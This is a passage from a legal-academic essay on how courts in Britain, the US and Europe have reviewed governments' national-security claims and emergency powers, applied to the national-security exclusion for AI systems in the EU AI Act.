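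Gross has also cited A. V. Dicey, the English constitutional lawyer. Dicey accepted that officials might have to act illegally in an emergency, and thought that those who did so in good faith should receive an Act of Indemnity, a statute that makes past illegal acts lawful. But Dyzenhaus points out that Dicey never recommended illegality as a response to emergencies. Dicey wanted legislation that let judges check whether officials had acted in a "spirit of legality".

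In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court took a position between Camden's and Gross's. Israel's domestic security service had interrogated terrorism suspects by shaking them violently, depriving them of sleep and holding them in painful positions. The criminal-law defence of necessity can excuse a person who commits an offence to prevent serious and immediate harm. The government argued that this defence also authorised interrogators to use these methods when a bomb might be about to explode.

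The Court held that the service had no such power. Necessity might excuse an individual interrogator at a trial, but it could not support general instructions on interrogation. If the state wanted the power, parliament would have to legislate for it, subject to Israel's basic laws. Camden had said much the same about the Licensing Act. The ruling differs from Gross's proposal because the interrogator relies on an existing legal defence, so a court has a legal standard by which to judge his claim.

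### Whether officials answer for it afterwards

A strict rule has little effect unless somebody enforces it. Entick won damages, but the jury found that secretaries of state had frequently issued similar warrants since 1688. On Camden's reading of the law, officials had therefore been acting illegally for more than seventy years before a court stopped them. Camden noted that such cases were hard to prove, because the only witnesses to a search might be the people who carried it out.

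Gross's proposal has a different weakness. Dyzenhaus argues that once a government adopts it as a model, officials will expect an indemnity and will usually be right. Just after an attack, a legislature is unlikely to punish people who say they prevented a worse one. Expecting an indemnity removes the uncertainty that was supposed to make officials hesitate.

The Israeli ruling left a similar opening. A court considers a necessity defence only if somebody prosecutes, and the Court said that the attorney general could adopt guidelines on when not to prosecute. If interrogators can predict from those guidelines that they will not face trial, they have something close to the general permission that the Court refused.

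Legislators can also relax a strict rule openly. *Entre certitude morale et discontinuité stricte* (Pfersmann, 2023) describes how West Germany built its post-war constitution on a rejection of reason of state, then amended it in June 1968 so that the state could intercept communications for security reasons without telling the person concerned. The amendment also allowed a body chosen by parliament to review interceptions in place of the courts. Opponents argued that the amendment violated principles the constitution had put beyond amendment. The Federal Constitutional Court decided that it touched those principles without violating them, although dissenting judges considered it void.

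The German example counts against the claim that a strict constitution prevents exemptions. But the German government had to amend the constitution publicly, defend the change in court and provide another reviewer, whereas Halifax's predecessors signed their warrants without doing any of this.

### The German limit on shooting down airliners

The same German court has enforced one limit without any exception for necessity. On 15 February 2006 it annulled the armed forces' statutory power to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists intended to use as a weapon. The state would have been killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground. Pfersmann connects the ruling with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means.

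A proportionality test would compare the number of people on the plane with the number in the building below. The court did not allow that comparison, however many lives were at stake. Pfersmann notes that German legal scholars are deeply divided over the ruling.

The limit is narrow. It protects passengers and crew who have no part in the attack, but the court did not find the same violation of dignity where only the attackers were on board. Although the court denied the state the power to shoot down a plane carrying innocent people, it left open how a criminal court should judge someone who did so anyway.

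An absolute limit suits an act that is easy to define and almost impossible to hide. Most AI safety rules concern testing, documentation and supervision, where a short delay in compliance may be reasonable in an emergency. A few uses of AI could still justify an absolute prohibition that, unlike those in the EU AI Act, would also bind security agencies.

### Applying AI safety rules to security agencies

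Under the third view, AI safety rules should apply to security agencies as they do to everyone else, which is what some campaigners wanted from the EU AI Act. An agency that could not follow a rule would have to identify it and justify the departure on the facts of that case. Like Entick's messengers, it would have to show that it had acted lawfully. An army could still use a translation system for ten years, but it would have to test it first.

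In the earlier example, an intelligence service learns of a planned bombing and wants to search seized messages with an untested model. On Camden's approach, the service must wait unless a statute allows it to start early. On Gross's approach, its director may use the model at once, but must then admit to breaking the testing rule and accept the consequences. If the model wrongly identifies a man and the police detain him, he should be able to claim compensation, as Entick did, even if the director avoids punishment because the search also stopped the bombing.

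Security agencies reply that disclosure would do harm. If the director explains why the service needed the model, the plotters' allies may learn which messages the service had seized and what the model can recognise, and no later ruling could undo the damage. Heath made a similar argument in 1627 when he said it was too early to reveal why the knights had been imprisoned.

The reply is a persuasive reason to keep targets, sources and a model's specific weaknesses secret, at least while an operation continues. It is a much weaker reason to hide which rule the agency broke, or to withhold the evidence from a judge in a closed hearing. Heath asked the court to presume a good reason without hearing it, and a closed hearing would remove most of his excuse for asking.

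Secrecy is a bigger problem for Gross's position than for Camden's. A judge can decide in private whether an agency broke a rule, but Gross, like Posner and Vermeule, relies on the public's judgment, and the public cannot judge actions it does not know about.

Camden's approach also depends on someone bringing a case. Entick knew whom to sue because the messengers had spent four hours in his house. A traveller whom a model wrongly flags may notice only a longer wait at the airport, and will probably never learn that an agency skipped a safety test. The law would therefore need to require the agency to report each departure from the safety rules to an independent body, even when it could safely tell no one else.

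## Who decides what counts as national security

A duty to report departures from the safety rules achieves little if an agency can decide for itself that its work concerns national security and that the rules never applied. English judges (over a tax), the EU's Court of Justice (over phone records) and World Trade Organization (WTO) panels (over tariffs) have had to rule on whether a government may make that decision alone.

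### Ship Money

By custom, English kings could order coastal towns to supply ships for defence in time of war. Charles I gave such an order in 1634, when England was at peace, and the next year he extended it to the inland counties, which paid in money. Parliament had not met since 1629 and had no say in it.

Early in 1637 the king asked his twelve senior judges whether this was lawful. They answered that when the whole kingdom was in danger he could make all his subjects contribute, and that he alone judged whether the danger existed and how to meet it. In modern terms, they read his power as a self-judging clause. All twelve signed, although George Croke and Richard Hutton later said they did so only to conform with the majority.

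John Hampden, a Buckinghamshire landowner, refused to pay an assessment of twenty shillings, and his case came before the same twelve judges. His lawyer, Oliver St John, accepted that the king was responsible for defending the country and that an actual invasion might justify taking property at once. But the king's writ had given the counties about seven months to get their ships ready, and a parliament could assemble much sooner. St John argued that the king therefore had time to ask for the money lawfully.

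St John checked the government's claim of urgency against its own timetable, so the court did not need to know anything secret. A judge could do the same when an intelligence service plans an AI system for a year and then says it has no time to test it.

The judges decided for the king in 1638 by seven votes to five. Chief Justice John Finch took the strongest position on that side, holding that even an Act of Parliament could not take away the king's power to defend the kingdom. On that view, no legislature could define security in a way that bound the ruler it meant to restrain. John Bramston, who had represented one of the Five Knights in 1627 and was now also a chief justice, voted for Hampden, but on a technical point.

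The court had given the king the final say on whether the country was in danger, but he soon lost it. The judges' close vote encouraged other people to refuse to pay, and most of the money he demanded in 1639 never arrived. A war with the Scots then forced him to call Parliament. In 1641 a statute declared the tax, the judges' opinion and the judgment against Hampden contrary to law. The statute prevented the king from imposing a tax on the basis of his own finding of danger, whatever he believed about the threat, but it did not define how serious a danger had to be.

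Schmitt's followers could argue that money and war settled the dispute, not legal argument. Money and war did largely give Parliament its chance, but the statute outlasted the crisis, and Camden relied on the episode in 1765 when he refused to accept state necessity as a defence.

### The Court of Justice's definition

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Several governments, including the British and French, argued that EU law therefore did not apply to surveillance carried out for that purpose. Two groups of cases tested the argument. Privacy International, a campaign group in London, challenged British intelligence agencies' power to obtain phone and internet records in bulk from communications companies. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, challenged rules that made companies keep such records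 on all their users for a year. The records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

The Court ruled on both cases on 6 October 2020. It accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but held that a state does not escape EU law merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. EU privacy law applies when a state orders a company to keep or hand over data, while national law governs interception that an intelligence service carries out itself, without imposing duties on a company.

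In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024) welcome this result but think the Court reasoned badly. In 2009 the Court treated the retention of records as a commercial activity, separate from any police work. In 2016 it held that the same EU directive also governed the authorities' access to the records, while admitting that such measures were characteristic of states. By 2020 it was saying that such measures could not be regarded as characteristic of states, because companies had to process the data. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou call part of this reasoning circular and believe its weakness helps explain why it did not persuade governments.

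The Court also defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. Ordinary crime does not qualify, even if it is serious.

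The records a state may order companies to keep depend on whether a threat counts as one to national security or as serious crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), gives the general rule that a state may not make companies retain everyone's records, whether to fight crime or to protect national security. But a state that faces a serious threat to national security may order this for a limited, renewable period, if a court or an independent body with binding powers can check that the threat exists. To fight serious crime, it may order only targeted retention, for certain places or groups of people.

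The Court rejected governments' claim to have the final say on whether EU law applied. But it also gave them a lawful route to mass surveillance that EU law had not clearly offered before, as Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou observe. A government therefore still gains a lot by classifying a threat as one to national security, even when a judge can review the classification.

### The French response

On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused the French government's request to find that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. It said it was not the role of a French administrative judge to police the division of powers between the EU and its members, or to deprive the Court's rulings of their binding force. According to BRIDGE Network, the German Constitutional Court had been willing to make such a finding. BRIDGE Network thinks the French judges wanted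 to avoid a conflict among courts.

But the Conseil held that the French constitution stands above EU law within France, and that a judge must set aside an EU rule if applying it would leave a constitutional requirement without effective protection and EU law offers no equivalent protection. It found no such equivalent for the constitutional aims of safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, keeping public order and fighting terrorism. The Conseil declined to say that the Court had exceeded its powers, but it reserved the right not to follow the Court if France's security required it.

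It did not have to use that right to save the security regime, because it found that France met the Court's test. It cited six terrorist attacks in 2020, which killed seven people and injured eleven, and two that the authorities foiled in early 2021. It also cited foreign espionage and the growing activity of radical groups. Its account of espionage included industrial spying, attacks on companies' reputations and the poaching of their experts.

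That last group of examples shows how a national court can accept a European definition and still decide much of what it covers. The Conseil measured the threat against a list of fundamental interests in a French statute, which includes the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests and the prevention of organised crime. The Court of Justice had referred to activities that could seriously destabilise the structures of a country. A foreign company that hires away a French firm's engineers does real damage, but is unlikely to destabilise the country in that way. The terrorist attacks alone would probably have satisfied the test in 2021, so the difference probably didn't change the outcome, but it could in a year with less terrorism.

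The government lost on some points. The Conseil d'État's *Connection data*, an English summary of the decision, explains that general retention for criminal investigations was unlawful except for less sensitive data, such as names, payment details and IP addresses. The government also had six months to provide for regular reassessment of the threat, which the decision itself defined as at least once a year, and to make binding the advice of the independent commission that reviews requests from the intelligence services. The law had allowed the prime minister to overrule the commission when it advised against access to these records, although this had never happened.

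The Conseil thought targeted retention unworkable for criminal investigations, since nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where. It relied instead on EU law that lets investigators order a company to freeze existing records quickly. Companies were keeping everyone's records for national security, so data retained because of the terrorist threat could also be used to investigate other serious crimes. In 2022 the Court of Justice held in an Irish murder case that the police may not access data that companies keep only for national security.

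EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* calls the corrections superficial and says they let the government keep its regime. Later events largely support this. In October 2021 the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) declared a serious and present threat and ordered companies to keep the data for a year. A year later the Première ministre's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) repeated the order. The same European ruling led to the opposite result in Belgium, where the Constitutional Court annulled the national retention law on 22 April 2021, one day after the French decision.

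EDRi's criticism understates one change. Before 2021, the duty to retain data had no end date and did not depend on any finding about the threat. Now the prime minister has to assert a particular threat in a dated public order, and people can ask a court to annul it. Two individuals did so within days of the 2022 order, and the Conseil d'État (2023) ruled on their case the following June. Retention itself hardly changed, but the government can no longer continue it without giving a reason.

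### The security clause in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the core of WTO law, has a security exception. Article XXI(b) allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, the arms trade or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

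The dispute is over how much of the clause the words "it considers" cover. The United States reads them as covering the whole clause, so a panel can only record that a member has invoked it. Under the other reading, the member judges what is necessary, but a panel judges whether one of the three situations exists.

An American delegate explained in 1947 that the drafters had to avoid a clause so tight that it prohibited real security measures, or so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial ones. The second concern arose in 1975, when Sweden restricted shoe imports on the ground that the decline of its shoe industry threatened its defence planning. Other members complained, but governments mostly avoided a formal decision on the clause for seventy years.

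A panel finally gave one in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia. It argued that the panel could not review its reasons, and the United States, which took part as a third party, agreed that the clause was self-judging. The panel disagreed and set a test with four steps:

1. The panel decides objectively whether one of the three situations existed. An emergency means armed conflict, a latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
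2. The member says which essential security interests are at stake. It has wide freedom here but must act in good faith, and it must explain more when the emergency is further from war.
3. The measure must have a plausible connection to those interests.
4. If it does, the member alone judges whether the measure is necessary.

The panel rejected Russia's argument about who decides, but still ruled in its favor. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, and that restricting transit across the border was a plausible response. The test is lenient because a government that can point to a real conflict can choose almost any related measure.

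A second panel applied the same test in 2020, under an identical clause in the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar in 2017. It had also prevented the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted beoutQ, a pirate service that was showing beIN's sports programmes. The panel accepted that an emergency existed and that keeping Qatari companies away from Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of ending all contact. But it found no connection between security and not prosecuting beoutQ, whose victims included sports bodies with no part in the dispute. Although the third step of the test looks weak, it was enough for the panel to accept one measure and reject the other. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries ended the case in 2022 after reconciling.

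The United States lost the next case, over the tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that it imposed in 2018. It had argued that imports were weakening industries its defence relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and in December 2022 the panels found that a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity was not an emergency in international relations comparable to war. The US government rejected the reports and repeated that the WTO had no authority to judge its security. It gave much the same answer that month when China complained about American export rules on advanced chips.

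The United States then appealed the steel reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington was blocking new appointments. A report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so these never did. The steel and aluminum tariffs remained, and in 2025 the United States raised them to 50 percent for most countries.

WTO panels have therefore won the legal argument but cannot enforce their view against the United States, the member that most firmly rejects it. The US objection has some merit when the facts are secret, since three trade specialists are poorly placed to assess an intelligence report. It has much less when the claimed emergency is a surplus of steel, which outsiders can measure. The first two cases also suggest that a modest test does not severely restrict governments, because it let them keep every measure they could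 plausibly connect to a real conflict.

### The case against Article 2(3)

The dispute over data retention continued in the EU AI Act, where governments secured a national-security exclusion that covers private contractors as well as public agencies. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou describe fierce negotiations over the exclusion, with France leading the states that refused to yield.

Vogiatzoglou argues that extending the AI Act's national-security exemption to contractors contradicts the Court's 2020 rulings, which limited the exception to purely governmental activity. In her view, the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation such as the Act, so the Court could refuse to apply the exemption as written.

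A good answer to this argument is that the 2020 rulings decided whether a state could release itself from duties that a directive already imposed on communications companies, whereas the AI Act's legislators were deciding which duties to create. The treaty does not require them to regulate every supplier of AI to an intelligence service, so leaving some out need not contradict anything. The case law is therefore a stronger reason for reading the exclusion narrowly than for striking it down.

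The facts may also differ from those of 2020, when the Court was dealing with companies that acted under orders. A firm that sells facial recognition software to a security service does so by choice, and the service may then run the software alone. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou identify the same gap with Pegasus, a spyware program that gives an agency complete access to a target's phone without the phone company's help. They propose that the Court ask whose rights the surveillance affects instead of who carries it out. EU fundamental rights would then apply to an agency's own operations too. That test would be clearer than the present one, but it would go well beyond what the Court decided in 2020, and governments that resisted the smaller step would resist this one too.

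### Separating national from public security

Any ruling on Article 2(3) would also have to define the limits of national security. Public security, which includes ordinary policing, falls within EU law, and the AI Act applies to it. But the two definitions have come to overlap. Under EU case law, threats to public security include threats to the functioning of institutions and essential services, the survival of the population and military interests. Each of these could equally be a threat to national security, and terrorism is treated as a threat to both.

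The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the nature and seriousness of the threat, and by the circumstances. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou think that ultimately only time separates the two, because a threat to national security is present or foreseeable, while the risk of disturbances to public security is general and permanent. In the French orders, the prime minister declares a threat present every October, so it starts to look permanent, and the distinction may do little to restrain a government.

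The distinction is particularly hard to apply to AI products. A court reviewing a data retention order can examine the threat that existed when the government issued it. But a company has to know whether the Act applies before it sells a system, and Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can predict at that stage when a foreseeable threat will become a general one. A system's purpose can also change while its code stays the same. For example, a state might buy software to watch a port for saboteurs during a period of tension, and the port authority might keep it afterward to look for smugglers. The work of intelligence services and the police also overlaps, since they often investigate the same terrorist plots.

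Courts have still identified claims that go too far. The European Court of Human Rights has never defined national security, but in 2008 it told Bulgaria that the term could not "be stretched beyond its natural meaning". Bulgaria had deported a man on national-security grounds, though the only specific allegation against him concerned drug trafficking. A court can reject such a claim without deciding how to treat borderline cases.

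### What a ruling could decide

Given its record, the Court of Justice seems more likely to narrow Article 2(3), without declaring any part of it invalid, than to uphold it exactly as governments wrote it. The Court has repeatedly held that a state relying on security to depart from EU law must prove that it needs to do so. Applied to the AI Act, this could mean that an agency or its supplier has to show that a system exclusively serves national security. The Court could also give "national security" its 2020 meaning, as the Commission's guidelines already do. Most border control and all ordinary policing would then stay within the Act.

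The boldest ruling would hold that private suppliers remain subject to the Act even when their only customer is a security service. Companies would have to test and document the systems they supply to these services. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou expect that the Court will sooner or later have to consider an exclusion of this kind and think it could again extend the reach of EU law. The French experience suggests that national courts would then decide how much changed in practice, and that some would let their governments continue most of what they were doing.

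No such case existed in December 2024, when Vogiatzoglou described a challenge as still to come. Laag, whose master's thesis *Beyond the Scope?* was written soon after the Act became law, also found no judgments on it. The time limit for asking the Court directly to annul a new EU law is about two months, which for the AI Act ended in autumn 2024. A challenge now has to come through a national court that refers a question to the Court, or through proceedings the Commission brings against a member state.

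A national case needs someone with a reason to sue. The most likely litigants are a company that contests a regulator's fine by arguing that its system was for national security, or a person who discovers that an agency has used an excluded system on them. The first kind of dispute can already arise over the Act's prohibitions, but it cannot arise over the postponed requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

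## How far courts test the government's evidence

A court that has agreed to hear a national-security case must still decide how much proof to ask for. It can read the evidence itself, accept an official's sworn summary, or take the government at its word. British and American judges have done all three, and in two of the American cases the evidence the judges had not seen became public decades later.

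### Accepting an official's sworn statement

In April 1915 a British cruiser stopped the *Zamora*, a Swedish steamship carrying about 400 tons of copper from New York to Stockholm. Britain claimed the copper as contraband, and a prize court, which decides who owns ships and cargoes seized in war, was holding it for trial. The War Department wanted the copper before then. A rule made by royal order required the judge to hand over a cargo once officials showed that the government wanted it, so he released the copper to the department.

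The Swedish company that was due to receive the copper appealed. In *The Zamora* (1916), the Privy Council, the highest court for such cases, held that the king could not change the law of prize by order. The judge had to decide for himself whether the government had a right to the cargo. The government had that right only if it urgently needed the copper for the war or for national security, and if there was a real dispute about the copper for a court to try. On urgency, the judge should normally treat an official's sworn statement as conclusive, because those responsible for national security "must be the sole judges of what the national security requires".

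That sentence became famous, but the government lost the case. The Director of Army Contracts had sworn only that the government desired the copper, not that it urgently needed it, and nobody had answered the other side's sworn statement suggesting that the court should release the cargo at once. The test was not hard to pass, since one more sentence from the Director would probably have settled the question of urgency. The company gained little by winning. The army already had the copper and might have used it up, so the company could only ask for damages, and only if it later won the case over the cargo itself.

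The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, returned to this ruling in a case about GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Margaret Thatcher's government had barred GCHQ's staff from national trade unions without consulting them, although governments had consulted them about every significant change in their conditions since 1947. In *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and Others* (1984), the House of Lords accepted that this would normally have been unfair. Lord Fraser said the government decides whether security outweighs fairness, because it alone has the information. But he said it must produce evidence that security was its actual reason. He cited *The Zamora* for both points.

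The government had thin evidence for its argument that consultation would have provoked the disruption it wanted to prevent, and it made the argument only in the Court of Appeal, after a judge had ruled against it. The unions' lawyer called it an afterthought. Fraser agreed that the cabinet secretary's affidavit did not directly support the argument, but thought the affidavit as a whole showed what Thatcher had feared. The fear was plausible, because staff had taken industrial action seven times between 1979 and 1981 and unions had boasted in circulars of hampering defence. A court looking for a pretext would still have asked why the government took so long to give such an important reason. A Labour government lifted the ban in 1997.

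Later judges relied more on Fraser's deference than on his demand for evidence. When Andrew Balfour, a former Foreign Office civil servant, claimed unfair dismissal, two ministers signed certificates to keep documents about the intelligence services out of the case. The Independent reported that the appeal judges upheld the certificates and cited Fraser in support. According to Statewatch, another senior judge, Simon Brown, told a conference of government lawyers that courts should be "less awestruck by the mantra of national security".

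American courts also let the government keep evidence out of a trial. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government offered the surviving crew as witnesses but refused to produce the Air Force's accident report, even for the judge to read alone, so he ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It held that a judge should not insist on reading a document if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The widows then settled for less than the judge had awarded.

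In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers obtained the declassified report. The investigators had found that an engine caught fire and that the Air Force had not made changes it had ordered to prevent such fires. They gave no details of the secret equipment. Federal judges refused to reopen the case, accepting that the Air Force could honestly have feared revealing details of the aircraft or its mission. But the report contained the evidence of negligence that the widows needed, and a judge could have seen that by reading it in private. An agency facing a lawsuit over an AI system's mistakes could also claim that disclosing its test results would reveal secrets.

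### Detention on trust

During the Second World War, Britain's Regulation 18B let the home secretary detain people without trial. The original wording required only that he be "satisfied" that detention was necessary, which *Liversidge v. Anderson in Retrospect* describes as an absolute discretion. After members of Parliament objected, the government changed the wording to require "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations. Simpson, a law professor who lectured on the subject in 1987, thought the detentions flagrantly violated the rule of law.

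Robert Liversidge, a prisoner in Brixton, sued for false imprisonment. The only question before the House of Lords in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941) was whether the home secretary had to give particulars of his grounds for the detention. Four of the five judges said he did not. As Green (2021) recounts in *Amid the clash of arms the laws are not silent*, Lord Maugham held that nobody could appeal against a decision the minister had made in good faith. Lord Macmillan argued that when the life of the whole nation was at stake, courts might give a regulation a meaning they would be slow to give it in peacetime.

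Lord Atkin dissented. Kiefel (2017), then chief justice of Australia, points out that he asked judges to give words their natural meaning, not to favour liberty in wartime. He complained that his colleagues were "more executive minded than the executive". He read "reasonable cause" to mean a cause that existed in fact, so a court could ask what it was. The majority's reading restored most of the discretion that Parliament had made the minister give up.

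Later judges sided with Atkin. Nearly forty years after the wartime detention case, Lord Diplock said in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Rossminster* (1980), a case about a tax raid, that the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably at the time.

The US Supreme Court was just as trusting in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the army removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen, was convicted for staying. The Court said it would examine a racial restriction with the greatest rigour, but then accepted the army's judgement that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that no court had taken any evidence on whether the removal was necessary.

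The US Department of Justice's *Confession of Error* describes evidence that the government withheld from the Supreme Court in the Japanese American internment cases. In the Ringle Report, naval intelligence had found that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who argued the government's cases, knew of the report but did not tell the Court, although lawyers in his own department had warned him that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence". He also did not disclose that other agencies had discredited claims that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy submarines.

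Researchers found the government's files in the early 1980s, and a federal judge then set aside Korematsu's conviction. The solicitor general's office did not admit until 2011 that Fahy had been wrong. The Los Angeles Times (2011) welcomed the admission, although historians had long documented the facts.

### Ruling on legal authority instead

A judge can sometimes avoid assessing the evidence about a threat by asking whether any law allows the government's response. That question was decisive in *Entick v Carrington* and in two of the best-known American rulings against a president.

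In 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, a Confederate sympathiser in Indiana, on a charge of plotting to steal weapons for the rebels. A military tribunal sentenced him to death, although Indiana's civilian courts were working normally. According to Hyman's *Milligan, Ex Parte*, the Supreme Court had avoided a clash over military arrests in 1863. It ruled for Milligan in 1866, after the war. Gillman, Graber and Whittington argue in *American Constitutionalism* (2013) that justices had earlier found jurisdictional reasons not to rule, but manipulated jurisdiction in Milligan's case so that they could.

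All nine justices thought the trial unlawful, but they disagreed about why. Justice David Davis and four others held that a military court could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, even if Congress allowed it. They said that martial law needs an actual invasion, not a threatened one. The other four, led by Chief Justice Salmon Chase, thought that Congress could have authorised the tribunal but had not. They also took the danger more seriously. Davis found "no hostile foot" in Indiana, while they said that the enemy had invaded the state and that a secret society was plotting insurrection there.

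Davis did not have to assess intelligence, because everyone knew that Indiana's courts were open. President Andrew Johnson had delayed Milligan's execution so that the Court could rule, and he accepted the result. He also stopped military trials of civilians in parts of the South where civilian courts were operating, and Congress then tried to reverse that decision.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He said that a stoppage would endanger American troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court did not dispute this. It ruled that no statute or constitutional power let him take the mills. Jackson agreed, and in a separate opinion he set out three categories of presidential action:

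1. The president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

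Jackson placed the seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and settling strikes, and those laws did not allow what Truman did. Truman returned the mills at once, and a strike of about seven weeks followed.

Under Justice Jackson's scheme, the legal source of a security power matters as much as the facts behind it. When the Biden administration invoked the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest models, it claimed to be acting with Congress's authorisation, which is Jackson's first category. A president who ordered the same reports after Congress had refused to authorise them would be in the third category, where presidential power is weakest, however dangerous the models were.

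### Testing the predicted harm and the response

In 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. The war was still going on, and the government asked the courts to stop publication. Lower-court judges heard the security evidence in closed session, and the Supreme Court received a secret brief listing the most sensitive items. The Court ruled that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

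Several justices in the majority expected publication to do some harm, but not harm certain and serious enough to justify blocking it without a statute. The newspapers resumed publishing. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case as solicitor general, later wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

British judges examined the government's reasoning more closely in the Belmarsh case, named after the prison that held most of the detainees. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the home secretary detain without charge foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain could not deport, for example because they might face torture. The government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights and detained sixteen people. The European Court of Human Rights describes the litigation in *A. and Others v.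 the United Kingdom* (2009).

The expert tribunal that Dyzenhaus discussed, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), found on the public evidence that al-Qaeda had created an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and said the secret evidence confirmed this. In December 2004 the House of Lords left the finding in place by eight votes to one, although two of the eight hesitated. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, accepted that terrorists might attack but did not believe they could destroy the life of the nation, and he thought laws like this one were the greater threat to it.

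The attorney general argued that Parliament and the executive should also judge the response. Seven of the nine judges rejected this, and the majority found the detention scheme disproportionate for three main reasons. It left British suspects at liberty, although SIAC had found that the threat came from citizens too. It let foreign suspects leave for any country that would take them, and two had left, one for Morocco and the other for France. The statute was broad enough to cover supporters of groups unconnected with the emergency. Lord Bingham added that SIAC had released one detainee on bail with an electronic tag and five telephone checks a day, and could not see why such conditions would not work for others.

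The judges reached these conclusions by comparing the government's account of the threat with the law it had passed and finding that the two did not match, so they did not have to doubt any intelligence report. They also held that the scheme discriminated against foreigners.

The judges quashed the derogation order, but under the Human Rights Act they could only declare the statute incompatible with the Convention, and the remaining detainees stayed in custody until March 2005. Statewatch reported that Parliament then passed a replacement in 13 working days. The new law introduced control orders, which could impose curfews and other restrictions on both citizens and foreigners. It ended the discrimination partly by exposing more people to restrictions, though these were milder than prison.

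Carlile's *Sixth Report of the Independent Reviewer* (2011) states that ministers had placed 48 people under control orders by December 2010. *Anti-terrorism control orders* describes the measures that replaced them in 2011 as similar in many ways. The European Court found that the government's detention scheme had violated the right to liberty. But it awarded much less compensation than usual, partly because the government had devised the scheme in good faith, according to ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009).

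The US Supreme Court asked much less of the government in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). President Donald Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, after calling during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The Court considered his campaign statements but upheld the policy because it could plausibly rest on a security reason unrelated to religion. The Court relied on a review in which officials had compared other countries' vetting of travellers, although the government kept the resulting report secret. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the report was only 17 pages long, and the majority replied that length was a poor measure of its quality.

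The majority also declared that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". Sotomayor answered that the majority was repeating its reasoning by accepting a security claim without testing it. Her comparison is fair with respect to how the Court treated the evidence, but the measures differed greatly, since the army had forced citizens from their homes and Trump's policy kept foreigners from entering the country. President Joe Biden revoked Trump's policy in 2021.

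### Patterns and counterexamples

| Case | Date | Had the danger passed? | Ground of decision | Did the government comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Milligan* | 1866 | Yes | Military courts could not try civilians there | Yes, though Congress resisted in the South |
| *The Zamora* | 1916 | No | No satisfactory evidence of a right to take the copper | It could not return the copper; damages left open |
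| *Liversidge* | 1941 | No | Good faith was enough | Government won |
| *Korematsu* | 1944 | Partly; the war continued, but an invasion was unlikely | Court accepted the army's judgement | Government won |
| *Youngstown* | 1952 | No | No legal authority for the seizure | Yes, at once |
| *Reynolds* | 1953 | No; the Cold War continued | Court accepted the claim of secrecy unread | Government won |
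| Pentagon Papers | 1971 | No | Government had not justified a ban | Yes |
| GCHQ | 1984 | Disputed; the last strikes were in 1981 | Affidavit showed a real security reason | Government won |
| Belmarsh | 2004 | No | Disproportionate and discriminatory | Yes, after about three months, with new restrictions |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* | 2018 | No | Plausible security reason | Government won |

The government lost half of these cases, but famous rulings are a poor guide to how often it loses. When courts defer to the government as a matter of routine, as in Balfour's case, the rulings attract little attention.

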